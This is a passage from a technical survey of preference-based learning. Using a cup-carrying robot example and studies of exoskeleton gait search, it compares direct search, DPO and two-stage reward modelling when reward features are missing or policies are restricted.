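A simple search could compare the behaviours two at a time, keeping the winner of each pair to compare with the next behaviour. With 31 answers per pair, or 93 in total, B is the final winner about 95% of the time, whatever order the behaviours are compared in. This search doesn't require measuring spill risk. A reward model that is linear in speed can't rank B first, however many answers it is trained on.

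The search succeeds because it doesn't describe the behaviours by their speed alone, not because it avoids scores. A Bradley-Terry model fitted with a separate score for each of the four behaviours would also put B first, because it doesn't describe them by speed alone either.

The same reasoning applies to a robot with adjustable settings. Suppose a setting $x$ always produces the same behaviour. Every property of that behaviour then depends on $x$, including properties that nobody measures. If $\phi(x)$ stands for the listed features and $m(x)$ for the missing ones, the value people place on the setting is

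$$u(x) = R\big(\phi(x),\, m(x)\big)$$

A reward model over the listed features has to approximate $R$ without $m$, but a search over settings needs only $u$, which is a function of $x$ no matter how many features are missing.

### A Bayesian search over walking gaits

Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, searched for comfortable ways of walking in Atalante, a motorised exoskeleton for people with impaired legs. Their algorithm, CoSpar, describes each gait by one or two parameters, such as step length, and assumes that the user attaches an unknown utility $f(x)$ to each gait $x$. It starts from a Gaussian-process prior, under which similar gaits probably have similar utilities. A probit model links utilities to answers:

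$$P(x_1 \succ x_2) = \Phi\left(\frac{f(x_1) - f(x_2)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the amount of noise in the user's judgement of a single gait. After each answer, CoSpar updates its belief about $f$. To choose the next gait, it draws a utility function at random from this belief and runs the gait that scores highest under it. Early draws differ a lot, so the user tries a wide range of gaits. As answers accumulate, the draws become more similar and the trials concentrate on gaits the user likes. CoSpar therefore learns little about the exact utility of bad gaits.

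Users had trouble remembering more than two trials, so they compared each gait only with the previous one. They could also ask for a longer or shorter step, and CoSpar recorded the suggested gait as preferred to the one just tried. In simulations with 100 random two-parameter utility functions, these suggestions always helped. Comparing each trial with the last one also yields more answers, 149 from 150 trials, whereas showing a fresh pair each time yields 75. The fresh-pair version learned most slowly.

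Three able-bodied people then tested the algorithm with 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. After 20 trials, each person walked with the gaits that had the highest, average and lowest estimated utility, in random order and without knowing which was which. All three ranked the gaits in the same order as CoSpar. Guessing would match a given ranking one time in six, and all three rankings one time in 216. One participant repeated the experiment with two pairs of parameters (step length with step duration, and step length with step width), and the rankings agreed again. This is good evidence that CoSpar can distinguish good gaits from bad ones, but it doesn't establish that the gait it ranked highest was the best of the 15.

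The researchers also measured how much energy the participants used, which a designer might well have chosen as a reward feature. Energy use didn't predict their preferences, because the exoskeleton moves the legs and users don't have to put effort into walking. CoSpar's search didn't depend on this measurement, so a designer's wrong guess that energy use mattered would have done no harm.

### Designers' choices in the set of candidates

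CoSpar fits a kind of reward model over gait parameters instead of measured outcomes. If a gait hurts the user's hips, the user's answers lower its estimated utility even though no sensor measures hip pain. The model can still be wrong if comfort drops sharply between two neighbouring step lengths, because it assumes that comfort changes smoothly. Tiredness or a slope could also change how comfortable a gait feels, and the user would then give contradictory answers about the same step length.

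The designer's assumptions also affect which gaits are available. CoSpar chooses from a library of gaits that an optimiser computed in advance. The optimiser typically minimises the mechanical energy needed to travel a given distance, subject to constraints on quantities such as step length and foot height. If every gait in the library jolts the hips, users can pick the one that jolts least, but their answers can't produce a smoother one.

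A larger set of candidates is more likely to contain a good one but is harder to search. Combining 15 step lengths with ten step durations gives 150 gaits, and six parameters with ten values each would give a million. CoSpar stores a covariance for every pair of gaits, so a million gaits would require a table with a trillion entries.

In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) write that earlier methods handled only a few parameters because of computational limits. Their algorithm, LineCoSpar, searches along one line through the parameter space at a time, and they report that it needed few trials in simulations and with people. They also found that people's preferences corresponded to objective measures of how dynamic a gait was, though utility functions differed between users. A search like this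 can therefore suggest features for a later reward model.

Other teams have applied preference-based tuning to different devices. Park and Collins cite work on ankle exoskeletons and on a soft back exosuit that helps with lifting and lowering. Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study walking assistance in *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*.

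### Racing policies without a score

In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues search for policies without fitting a utility function. One of their motivations is medical treatment, where it is hard to put a patient's death on the same numerical scale as other outcomes. Their method uses an evolution strategy, which creates a batch of policies by random variation, keeps the best few, and creates the next batch from those. It needs only a ranking of the policies, so comparisons can replace numerical rewards.

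To rank a batch, the algorithm runs a race. It runs policies $X$ and $Y$ $n$ times each and compares every run of $X$ with every run of $Y$. The share of these $n^2$ pairs in which the run of $X$ is better estimates the probability that $X$ beats $Y$, with pairs that can't be ranked counting as half a win. The algorithm then puts an interval around the estimate:

$$\hat S(X,Y) \pm \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2K^2 n_{\max}}{\delta}}$$

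Here $K$ is the number of policies in the race, $n_{\max}$ is the most runs any policy may have, and $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of a mistake. Once the whole interval is above one half, the algorithm counts $X$ as better than $Y$. It ranks the policies by how many others they beat, and stops running a policy once it is clearly among the winners or losers.

Counting rivals is necessary because preferences between policies can form a cycle, even when everyone agrees on the order of the individual runs. Suppose there are nine possible runs, ranked from 1 (worst) to 9 (best). Policy $X$ is equally likely to produce runs 2, 4 and 9, policy $Y$ runs 1, 6 and 8, and policy $Z$ runs 3, 5 and 7. Then $X$ beats $Y$, $Y$ beats $Z$ and $Z$ beats $X$, each in five of the nine possible pairings of runs.

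Busa-Fekete and colleagues therefore aim for the Smith set, the smallest group of policies in which every member beats every policy outside the group. If the race is long enough to settle the comparisons, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the winners include the whole Smith set or, if the set is too big to fit among them, all belong to it.

This rule ignores how much better one run is than another. For example, a robot that walks briskly on three runs out of four and rushes on the fourth has an average true reward of 0.95, slightly below the 1 of a robot that always walks slowly. If people always pick the better run, the first robot wins 75% of the comparisons, so the race favours it. The rule could similarly favour a policy that is usually a little better but occasionally causes a serious accident.

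The race also needs far more comparisons than people can make. With 200 runs of each of two policies, there are 40,000 pairs to compare. A program can easily make that many comparisons, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues used one in their tests, which had ten candidates and up to 300 runs of each. They found that the race needed fewer runs than one based on numerical scores, with similar or better accuracy in most cases. But someone has to write the program's rule for deciding which run is better, and a property that the rule omits has no effect on the search.

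People could instead give one answer for each new pair of runs. In the cup example, with four candidates, $\delta = 0.05$ and $n_{\max} = 1000$, the interval for B against A would typically exclude one half after about 315 answers. That is ten times as many as a simple majority needs to be right 95% of the time. The number of answers needed grows with the inverse square of a policy's lead over 50%, so halving the lead quadruples it.

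Searching over behaviours by comparison uses no reward features, but the policies still depend on the available inputs. A robot that can't sense how full a cup is can't learn to slow down for fuller cups, however clearly people prefer it. Tien and colleagues' feeding robot learned to keep food on its spoon without sensing the food, but only because the same kind of motion worked every time.

### Searches that bring the features back

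Some methods that search by comparison still describe the candidates through a fixed set of features. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, CMA-ES-IG, for teaching robots how to hand over objects or make expressive gestures. The algorithm represents each motion by a few numerical features and keeps a normal distribution over their possible values. In each round it draws many points from the distribution, groups them into clusters, and shows the user the motion at the centre of each cluster. The user ranks the motions, and the algorithm moves the distribution towards the preferred ones. It also estimates a reward that is linear in the same features.

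In the user study, an autoencoder (a neural network that compresses each motion and then reconstructs it) reduced each handover to four numbers and each gesture to six. An autoencoder keeps the information that helps it reconstruct a motion, which may not be the information people care about. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* makes this criticism of features learned from robot behaviour alone. It proposes learning them instead from the behaviours users choose to look at while customising a robot. Features learned this way from 25 people worked better than autoencoder-style features for a separate group of 42.

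CMA-ES-IG tolerates missing features only partially. Users see the motion itself when they rank it, so a property missing from the representation can still affect the search. But if two handovers are represented by the same four numbers and one brings a spoon uncomfortably close to the user's face, the algorithm can't distinguish them, so it can't move towards the more comfortable one.

The experiments don't measure this tolerance. In simulations with a known reward, the reward was linear in the algorithm's representation, so nothing relevant was missing. In the user study, 14 people rated the methods from 0 to 8. CMA-ES-IG scored 5.18 for how well the robot seemed to adapt, compared with 4.48 for a method that chose only the most informative questions. It scored 5.50 for ease of use, compared with 4.87 for the same kind of evolutionary search without clustering. These ratings measure people's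 experience of teaching the robot, not the quality of the final motions.

In the simulations, all three methods estimated users' preferences less accurately when the search space had more dimensions. Simulated users ranked four motions at a time, 30 times in all. Dennler and colleagues measured the agreement between estimated and true weights on a scale where 1 is perfect, and averaged it over the session. For CMA-ES-IG, average agreement fell from 0.88 with four dimensions to 0.52 with 32, and agreement fell further for the other two methods.

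A method that learns from preferences can still be no more tolerant of missing or wrong features than an ordinary reward model. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) presents preference-based reinforcement learning as more robust than learned reward models, which it describes as vulnerable to misspecification. But its algorithm assumes that the reward is linear in a known set of trajectory features. In each round, the algorithm draws two sets of weights from its current posterior and computes the best policy for each, and a rater compares one run from each policy.

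If speed were the only feature in the cup example, the algorithm would propose only rushing and standing still, so the rater could never choose brisk walking. Comparing trajectories therefore doesn't protect this algorithm against a missing feature, though Agnihotri and colleagues may well be right that it has other advantages.

### Properties that people overlook

People can correct for a missing feature only if they notice it. Suppose they watch the cup-carrying robot from across a room and give spill risk only a fraction $a$ of its proper weight. They then value brisk walking at $2 - 0.4a$ and rushing at $3 - 4a$. If $a$ is below about 0.28, most of them will prefer rushing, and collecting more answers would make the search more likely to choose it wrongly.

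Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes two reasons why people may split almost evenly between two options. The options may really be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that is hard to see. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a person's answer are

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that the person would perceive after careful thought, $\beta$ is how attentive they are, and $\eta$ is a bias from another source, such as the order of the options. The Bradley-Terry model is the case with $\beta = 1$ and $\eta = 0$.

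With no bias, low attention makes the search slower but doesn't change which option usually wins. If $\beta$ is 0.5, people prefer brisk to slow walking 57% of the time instead of 65%, and a majority vote needs about 120 answers instead of 30 to be right 95% of the time. If $\beta$ is zero, the answers contain no information about the reward. A bias can reverse the result, because people will usually pick the worse option if $\eta$ favours it by more than $\beta\Delta$.

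When people's attention differs between pairs, methods that count wins against each rival separately have an advantage over methods that fit scores. Suppose $P$ is the best of three policies, $Q$ is second and $R$ is worst, but only the difference between $Q$ and $R$ is easy to see. People prefer $P$ to $Q$ 55% of the time, $P$ to $R$ 55% of the time, and $Q$ to $R$ 80% of the time. With 100 answers per pair, $P$ wins 110 comparisons in total and $Q$ wins 125. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons ranks options by their total wins, so it puts $Q$ first, even though people prefer $P$ to $Q$ more often than not. Busa-Fekete and colleagues' race puts $P$ first because $P$ beats both rivals. Xing gives a similar example and proves that comparison data alone can't generally separate reward from attention and bias.

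The problem also appears in real data. Xing found cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two language models. The cycles were larger than chance would explain, and no single score per model can reproduce them. Uneven attention could cause them, but so could differences in what people care about. In a separate set of visual comparisons, the sensitivity of people's answers to the true difference varied sixfold between people.

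The user's attention may matter most towards the end of a search, when the remaining candidates are all fairly good and hard to tell apart. This is partly why CMA-ES-IG shows the centres of clusters, which look more different from each other than random draws do. As their estimate of the user's preference improves, methods that only ask informative questions tend to show motions that are easy to tell apart but mediocre, so they collect few answers about the kind of behaviour the robot will end up using.

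### New conditions and new devices

A search's result applies to the conditions in which people made their comparisons. Suppose they test the cup-carrying robot with a half-full cup, which cuts every spill risk to a fifth of its usual value. Brisk walking is then worth 1.92 and rushing 2.2, so 57% of people prefer rushing and a long enough search will choose it, even though rushing with a full cup is worth −1.

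A reward model with the right features could learn the correct weights of 1 on speed and −2 on spill risk from the same half-full comparisons. Given the spill risks for a full cup, it would switch to brisk walking without new comparisons. The search doesn't learn why people preferred one behaviour to another, so it can't predict their preferences when the same behaviour has different consequences.

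Short trials with a few volunteers may also miss what matters in daily use. The people who tested CoSpar were able-bodied, whereas Atalante is meant for people with impaired mobility, who may find different gaits comfortable. Twenty short trials are unlikely to reveal a pressure point that starts to hurt after an hour.

Park and Collins note that search methods typically need new user trials when the device or its control settings change. Their method learns a reward over outcomes and a separate model of which outcomes each setting produces. After 1,000 simulated comparisons, they used the method to choose settings, without further trials, under 210 different restrictions, each limiting four of the controller's eight parameters.

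CoSpar's utility function could also be optimised under such restrictions, since it gives a value to every gait. But it is accurate mainly around the gaits the user liked, and a restriction might rule those out. The limitation is greater for a new exoskeleton with different controls, because the utility function covers only the old settings. A reward over outcomes such as comfort or energy use would still apply, although someone would have to measure the outcomes the new settings produce.

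### Evidence for the tolerance claim

None of these studies compares the policies that a search method and a reward-model method produce when the same property is removed from both. Park and Collins removed outcomes only from their own reward model. Tucker and colleagues show that people can find gaits they like without a list of outcomes, but they didn't test whether a reward model would have done worse. The claim that search is less affected by missing features therefore rests mainly on reasoning about how each method describes behaviour.

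Researchers could test this directly with Park and Collins's simulated users by hiding some outcomes from the reward model and giving a search over the eight controller parameters the same number of trials. Hiding outcomes wouldn't affect the search, because it never uses them. With few trials, the reward model might still choose better settings, since a rough description of what people want can be more useful than a sparse search of eight dimensions. With more trials, the search should keep improving while the missing outcomes limit the reward model. The number of trials the search needs to overtake the reward model would depend on how much the hidden outcomes matter, and a wearer who needs two minutes per trial may never complete that many.

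## When direct preference optimisation beats a reward model, and when it does not

A search by comparison needs people to keep judging new trials, whereas direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from comparisons they have already made. Neither method needs a list of reward features, but a DPO policy implicitly defines a reward, and that reward can be misspecified too.

### The reward inside the policy

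DPO starts from the objective that two-stage learning uses for language models, with its Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The best policy under that objective is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(R(y)/\beta\big)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

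$$R(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

The last term is the same for every behaviour (for a chatbot, it is the same for every reply to a given prompt). The Bradley-Terry model depends only on differences in reward, so this term cancels. DPO then puts the policy it is training, $\pi$, in place of $\pi^*$ and makes the recorded answers as probable as possible. If people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss for that comparison is

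$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

The policy's implicit reward is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It is positive for behaviours that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. With $\beta = 1$, doubling a behaviour's probability gives it an implicit reward of about 0.69.

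This derivation works only if the policy class contains $\pi^*$. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) points out that the original argument assumes a tabular policy, in which the probability of each possible reply to each possible prompt can be adjusted separately. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and replies, so changing the probability of one reply also changes others.

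### The cup example with two kinds of policy

Suppose the cup-carrying robot's reference policy chooses walking slowly (A), walking briskly (B) and rushing (C) equally often. The policy's average true reward is 0.53. Let $\beta = 1$, and suppose people compare each pair equally often.

If the policy can give each behaviour any probability, DPO recovers the differences in true reward exactly. The trained robot walks briskly 62% of the time and rushes 5% of the time, for an average true reward of 1.28. Two-stage learning with speed as its only feature gives speed a weight of −0.80, and the resulting robot walks slowly 61% of the time, for an average true reward of 0.92.

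DPO does better here, even without any measurement of spill risk, because it can raise the probability of brisk walking without raising that of rushing. But if the policy, too, can depend only on speed, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\theta s)$, its implicit reward is $\theta s$ plus a constant. DPO then fits $\theta = -0.80$ and produces the same policy as two-stage learning, with the same average true reward of 0.92.

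The advantage therefore came from the free policy. A reward model with a separate score for each behaviour would also have reached 1.28.

### Which class is misspecified

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, by Ruizhe Shi, Minhak Song and colleagues, compares the two methods in the general case. It assumes perfect optimisation and unlimited comparisons between behaviours sampled from the reference policy, so any difference between the methods comes from what their model classes can express. The paper scores each policy by the quantity both methods are meant to maximise, average true reward minus the KL penalty.

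This table gives those scores for the cup example. The last two columns give the scores if people compare A with B nine times as often as they compare either with C. The reference policy scores 0.53.

| Reward model uses | Policy class | Two-stage, equal mix | DPO, equal mix | Two-stage, mostly A against B | DPO, mostly A against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and spill risk | Free | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
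| Speed and spill risk | Speed only | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Speed only | Free | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Speed only | Speed only | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Shi and colleagues prove that both methods reach the best possible score when both classes are realisable, though their training can differ. Online DPO collects new comparisons during training, on behaviours sampled from the current policy or from distributions close to it. With a suitable sampling rule, its loss approximates the true objective, but the approximation can be poor when rewards are large or the implicit reward fits them badly.

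### Why two-stage learning wins with a limited policy

If only the policy class is misspecified, two-stage learning does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. It recovers the true reward from the comparisons, then looks for the policy in the class that scores highest on that reward. DPO looks for the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the comparisons, which may be a different policy.

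Shi and colleagues illustrate the difference with three options, where the first two have a reward of 12 and the third has a reward of 0. With $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference policy, the trained policy has one adjustable number, $x$, between −4 and 4. Its probabilities for the three options are proportional to $e^{x/2}$, $e^{-x/2}$ and 1, so it can't make both good options more likely than the bad one.

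Two-stage learning almost stops picking one of the good options. At $x = 4$, the policy picks one good option 87% of the time, the other 2% and the bad one 12%. Its score is about 9.9, compared with 8 for the reference policy. DPO stays at $x = 0$ and keeps picking the bad option a third of the time. Any other value of $x$ would rank one good option above the other, which contradicts people's answers, and would also rank one good option below the bad one.

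The policy at $x = 4$ predicts people's preferences poorly but satisfies them well. Two-stage learning can find it because the reward model already predicts people's answers, so the policy doesn't have to. Collecting new comparisons doesn't help DPO in this example. Training returns to $x = 0$ even with the sampling rule that brings online DPO close to the true objective in the realisable case.

In the cup example, this advantage is tiny if people compare every pair equally often (0.74 against 0.73). It is much larger with the lopsided mix, because the mix affects DPO's fit but not that of a reward model with both features. A designer can use the theorem to tell which method will do at least as well as the other, but not whether the difference will matter.

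Language models may often be in this position. A reward model only has to judge a finished reply, but a policy writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the ideal probability of each token depends on how replies that begin that way are likely to turn out under the reference policy. This function is harder to represent, so a policy model is more prone to misspecification than a reward model of the same size. Shi and colleagues suggest that this is why a small reward model can give acceptable results, and cite a system that paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

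### Why DPO wins with a limited reward model

A missing reward feature makes the reward class misspecified, but it does not necessarily affect the policy class. If the policy class still contains $\pi^*$, DPO reaches the best possible score, while two-stage learning can score lower.

Shi and colleagues use the same three options but move the restriction to the reward model, which must score the bad option at the average of the two good ones. The good options are equally popular, so the best fit gives all three the same score. Optimising a constant reward leaves the policy at the reference, however bad the bad option is. An unrestricted policy trained directly on the same comparisons can learn to avoid that option.

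When the reward model lacks a feature, DPO stays optimal because it doesn't use the reward model's feature list, and a policy class that contains $\pi^*$ also has an implicit reward that matches the true one up to a constant. DPO has no special protection against gaps in what its own policy can express.

For example, if the best policy slows down for fuller cups but the robot can't sense how full a cup is, that policy is outside the policy class, so DPO loses its guarantee.

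### When both classes are limited

The reward model class and the policy class are isomorphic if the reward model and the policy's implicit reward can express exactly the same functions, up to a constant. Two-stage learning and DPO then perform equally well, even when both classes are misspecified. Both methods fit the same functions to the same comparisons, so they find the same reward, and DPO's policy is already the best one for that reward.

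Online DPO can beat both. Shi and colleagues change the three rewards to 24, 12 and 0 and keep the policy with one adjustable number. Ordinary DPO settles at $x \approx 1.5$ and scores about 15.6. It can't go higher because raising the best option also pushes the middle option below the worst one, which makes the policy worse at predicting comparisons between those two.

Online DPO draws its comparisons from the current policy. As the best option becomes more common, comparisons between the other two become rare and have less influence on the fit. Training pushes $x$ to its limit of 4, and the score rises to about 20.3. The policy still ranks the middle and worst options in the wrong order, but it rarely has to choose between them.

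In the cup example with only speed available, sampling from the current policy gives a speed weight of about −0.52 and a score of 0.74. That is hardly better than the 0.73 from an equal mix of comparisons, but well above the 0.51 from the lopsided mix. Repeatedly refitting a speed-only reward model to comparisons from its latest policy would give the same result, so the improvement comes from fresh comparisons rather than from doing without a reward model.

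If both classes are misspecified and one is larger, either method can do better. Shi and colleagues prove this with constructed examples, some of them extreme. In one, the reward class contains a single function, which happens to produce a better policy than DPO does (0.73 against 0.67). In another, two-stage learning does worse because its larger reward class contains an exaggerated version of the true reward, but by the paper's formula the scores differ by only about five millionths. These examples rule out a general ranking of the methods, but they don't show how large the differences are in practice.

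### Many candidate features, few that matter

With limited data, DPO can be worse than reward learning even if neither class is misspecified. Suppose a reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, where $k$ is much smaller than $d$. A reward model can exploit this by looking for a fit with few nonzero weights. Shi and colleagues study a task with two tokens, where the reward for the first token has this sparse form. They measure the average squared error in the learned reward differences. After $n$ comparisons, it is of order

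$$\frac{k\log d}{n}\ \text{ for a sparse reward model, and }\ \frac{d}{n}\ \text{ for DPO}$$

When 10 of 1,000 features matter, $k\log d$ is about 69, so DPO's error is roughly 14 times as large if the hidden constants are similar.

DPO can't exploit the sparsity because its weights for the first token have to capture the sum of that token's own reward and the expected benefit of the next token. The first token's reward depends on a few features, but the expected benefit depends on the reference policy and can involve all the features, so the sum is no longer sparse. If a policy instead chose a whole reply at once, using the same linear features as the reward model, both methods would have the same sparse target and this difference would disappear.

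The result favours reward models when a designer includes many features that turn out to be irrelevant. Shi and colleagues cite work in which a good reward model needed only about 4% to 8% of its feature weights.

The proof assumes that the weights for the second token are known, and it doesn't cover longer replies. The lower bound on DPO's error applies only when $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors, or about a million comparisons for 1,000 features. The $k\log d/n$ rate also requires a reward model limited to $k$ nonzero weights, and finding the best such model can mean searching through very many feature combinations. A faster method, which penalises the total size of the weights, has a guarantee of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. With a million comparisons, that is about 0.008, while $d/n$ is 0.001. The theory therefore doesn't prove that the faster method beats DPO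 where the lower bound applies, though it may still do so.

### Tests on a small language model

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2-large, a language model with 774 million parameters. An existing model that scores how harmless a reply is served as the true reward. To limit the policy, they froze the first half of its layers, and to limit the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. They compared two-stage learning with online DPO, using three random seeds:

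| Reward model | Policy | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | Limited | Two-stage learning |
| Limited | Fully trainable | DPO |
| Limited | Limited | DPO |

The first two results match the theory, and the third is one of the outcomes it allows. Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's win there to a weak reward model. With the true reward and a fully trainable policy, two-stage learning's advantage grew with the scale of the rewards, as the analysis of online DPO predicts.

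Freezing layers limits a reward model differently from removing an input such as spill risk. Also, in every experiment where the reward model was supposed to be realisable, the researchers gave two-stage learning the true reward instead of fitting one. Two-stage learning's win with a limited policy is therefore evidence of what a perfect reward model could do, but not of how well a reward model could learn from people's answers.

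A further experiment did fit both methods to data, using between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons of which reply was better or safer. With fewer comparisons, a separate reward model predicted both kinds of judgement better than DPO's implicit reward. This supports the idea that DPO needs more data, but it doesn't show that sparsity is the cause.

Shi and colleagues also cite larger experiments by other teams, in which reinforcement learning tended to beat DPO when the reward model was good, but DPO did better when the reward model was relatively weak.

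### How DPO can end up below its starting policy

In the three-option example where the first and second options are equally good, DPO fails to improve on the reference policy. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO can also make the policy worse, even with unlimited comparisons, perfect optimisation and answers that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

They explain this geometrically. The true rewards of all possible replies define a point in a space with one dimension per reply. The implicit rewards that a policy can express form a surface in this space, with at most as many dimensions as the policy has parameters. If the true reward is on the surface, DPO finds it. Otherwise, DPO picks the point on the surface whose predictions are closest to people's answers. A misspecified reward model is fitted in the same way, and in both cases the result depends on the mix of comparisons.

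Their example has three replies with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and gives the replies probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, respectively. It starts out uniform, with an average reward of 2. It can make the first reply more likely only by making the second less likely, and vice versa.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third replies. People prefer the first, so DPO makes $\theta$ positive. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of the second reply, which is the best of the three, drops from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls to about 1.85. The policy now favours the first reply over the second, although people prefer the second. If nearly all the comparisons are instead between the first and second replies, DPO makes $\theta$ negative, and the average reward rises to about 2.20.

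This example doesn't depend on rare behaviour, because the starting policy produces each reply a third of the time. Earlier work had argued that DPO needs the reference policy to cover all relevant replies, but Gopalan and colleagues conclude that this coverage isn't enough. In a talk on this work, *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan says that there is in general no way to predict whether the outcome will be good or bad. A developer could still check by retraining on a different mix of comparisons, which can also reveal a misspecified reward model.

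Two-stage learning with an accurate reward can't end up with a lower average reward than its starting policy. The starting policy is in the policy class and has no KL penalty, so another policy can replace it only if the gain in reward is at least as large as the new policy's penalty. This guarantee depends on the reward being accurate. In the cup example, suppose people compare only A and B, and both the reward model and the policy depend only on speed. Two-stage learning and direct preference optimisation then both fit a weight of +0.6 on speed. With either method, the robot rushes 54% of the time and its average true reward drops from 0.53 to 0.10.

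### AuxDPO

AuxDPO, the remedy Gopalan and colleagues propose, uses the fact that a limited policy can't respond to every difference in reward. They consider policies close to the reference, where a large $\beta$ keeps them. In this region, two-stage learning can arrive at the same policy from different reward functions, because some changes in reward don't affect which way the policy should move.

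AuxDPO adds an adjustable offset $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each reply in the training data. The offsets help to predict people's answers, but only in ways that have no effect on the policy two-stage learning would choose. In symbols, they have to satisfy

$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\delta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) = 0$$

where $\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ gives the change in the log-probability of $y$ when each of the policy's parameters changes slightly. With prompts, the sum also averages over them.

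In the example with three replies, those changes are 1, −1 and 0, so the condition says that the first two offsets must be equal. Subtracting 1 from every reward, which changes no comparison, gives the list (1, 2, 0). AuxDPO can split it into two parts:

$$(1, 2, 0) = (-0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0) + (1.5,\ 1.5,\ 0)$$

The first part is the policy's implicit reward, and the second is the offsets. DPO alone had to fit people's preference for the first reply over the third by raising the first reply's probability. With AuxDPO, the offsets account for that preference, and the policy moves towards the second reply. The mix of comparisons no longer matters if people have compared enough different pairs to determine all the reward differences.

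For the cup robot, with a speed-only policy and mostly A-against-B comparisons, the same calculation gives AuxDPO a speed weight of −1 and a score of 0.70. DPO scored 0.51, and the best speed-only policy scores 0.74. AuxDPO falls slightly short of the best score because its theory is exact only as $\beta$ becomes large.

Applying this to a language model is harder. The theory assumes many more possible replies than parameters, which leaves many offsets that satisfy the condition. A training set usually contains far fewer replies than the model has parameters, so the only exact solution may be to set every offset to zero, which turns AuxDPO back into DPO. The implementation for large models therefore only penalises violations of the condition, one batch at a time, and keeps the offsets from shrinking to zero. The theoretical guarantee doesn't cover this version.

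The method still did well in tests. Gopalan and colleagues trained the language model Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. They trained it on either UltraFeedback, a general set of preference data, or MMLU-Pro questions with the correct answers as the preferred replies. Before this training, the model answered 25.4% of the test questions correctly. IPO and DPOP are two other variants of DPO.

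| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

Training on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered the model's scores in several subjects, including history (from 38.1% to 32.6%) and law (from 27.3% to 23.6%). AuxDPO raised the original scores in both subjects. It also had the largest gains in nearly all the tests with two smaller models, although IPO beat it once.

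The researchers also varied how much of the model they trained. AuxDPO clearly beat DPO when they trained only the last block or a small set of added parameters, where the policy class is most restricted. This fits the misspecification explanation, but AuxDPO's adjustable variables and penalty could help for other reasons, and the researchers didn't measure how far the true reward was from what the policy could express. They also didn't include two-stage learning, so the experiments don't test the central prediction that AuxDPO moves the policy towards the two-stage result.

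### Direct training for control tasks

*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) trains policies for simulated robots directly on preferences. It scores a policy by how well its behaviour agrees with people's choices between recorded segments, then trains the policy to raise that score. With preference labels from real people, the method did as well as or better than methods that fitted a reward model first. This is evidence that direct training can work outside language models, but the paper doesn't isolate the effect of a missing feature.

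### Errors in the preference model

Even with a realisable policy class, DPO can fail if people's answers don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by combining a model of people's preferences with the probabilities that the reference policy gives to replies. Its estimates approach the right values as data accumulate if either the preference model or the reference probabilities are correct. A developer who generated the replies may know those probabilities, so the estimates can still be sound when the preference model is wrong. The method doesn't expand the range of behaviours that a limited policy can express.

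*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) drops the assumption of a logistic curve and estimates from the data how differences in reward translate into choices. This can correct a wrong curve, but it assumes that the policy class contains the best policy. In the cup example, changing the curve can't repair an implicit reward that depends only on speed, because B against A and C against B would still look like the same comparison.

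## How reward-model methods detect and repair feature errors

A reward based only on speed can't rank the cup-carrying robot's behaviours correctly, however the learner fits it, but adding spill risk to the feature set would solve the problem. An explicit reward has a practical advantage here because an engineer can read the feature list, extend it and rescore every recorded trajectory, whereas a direct search over behaviours needs new comparisons when conditions change. The engineer can make this repair only after somebody notices that a feature is missing.

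### Corrections that no known feature explains

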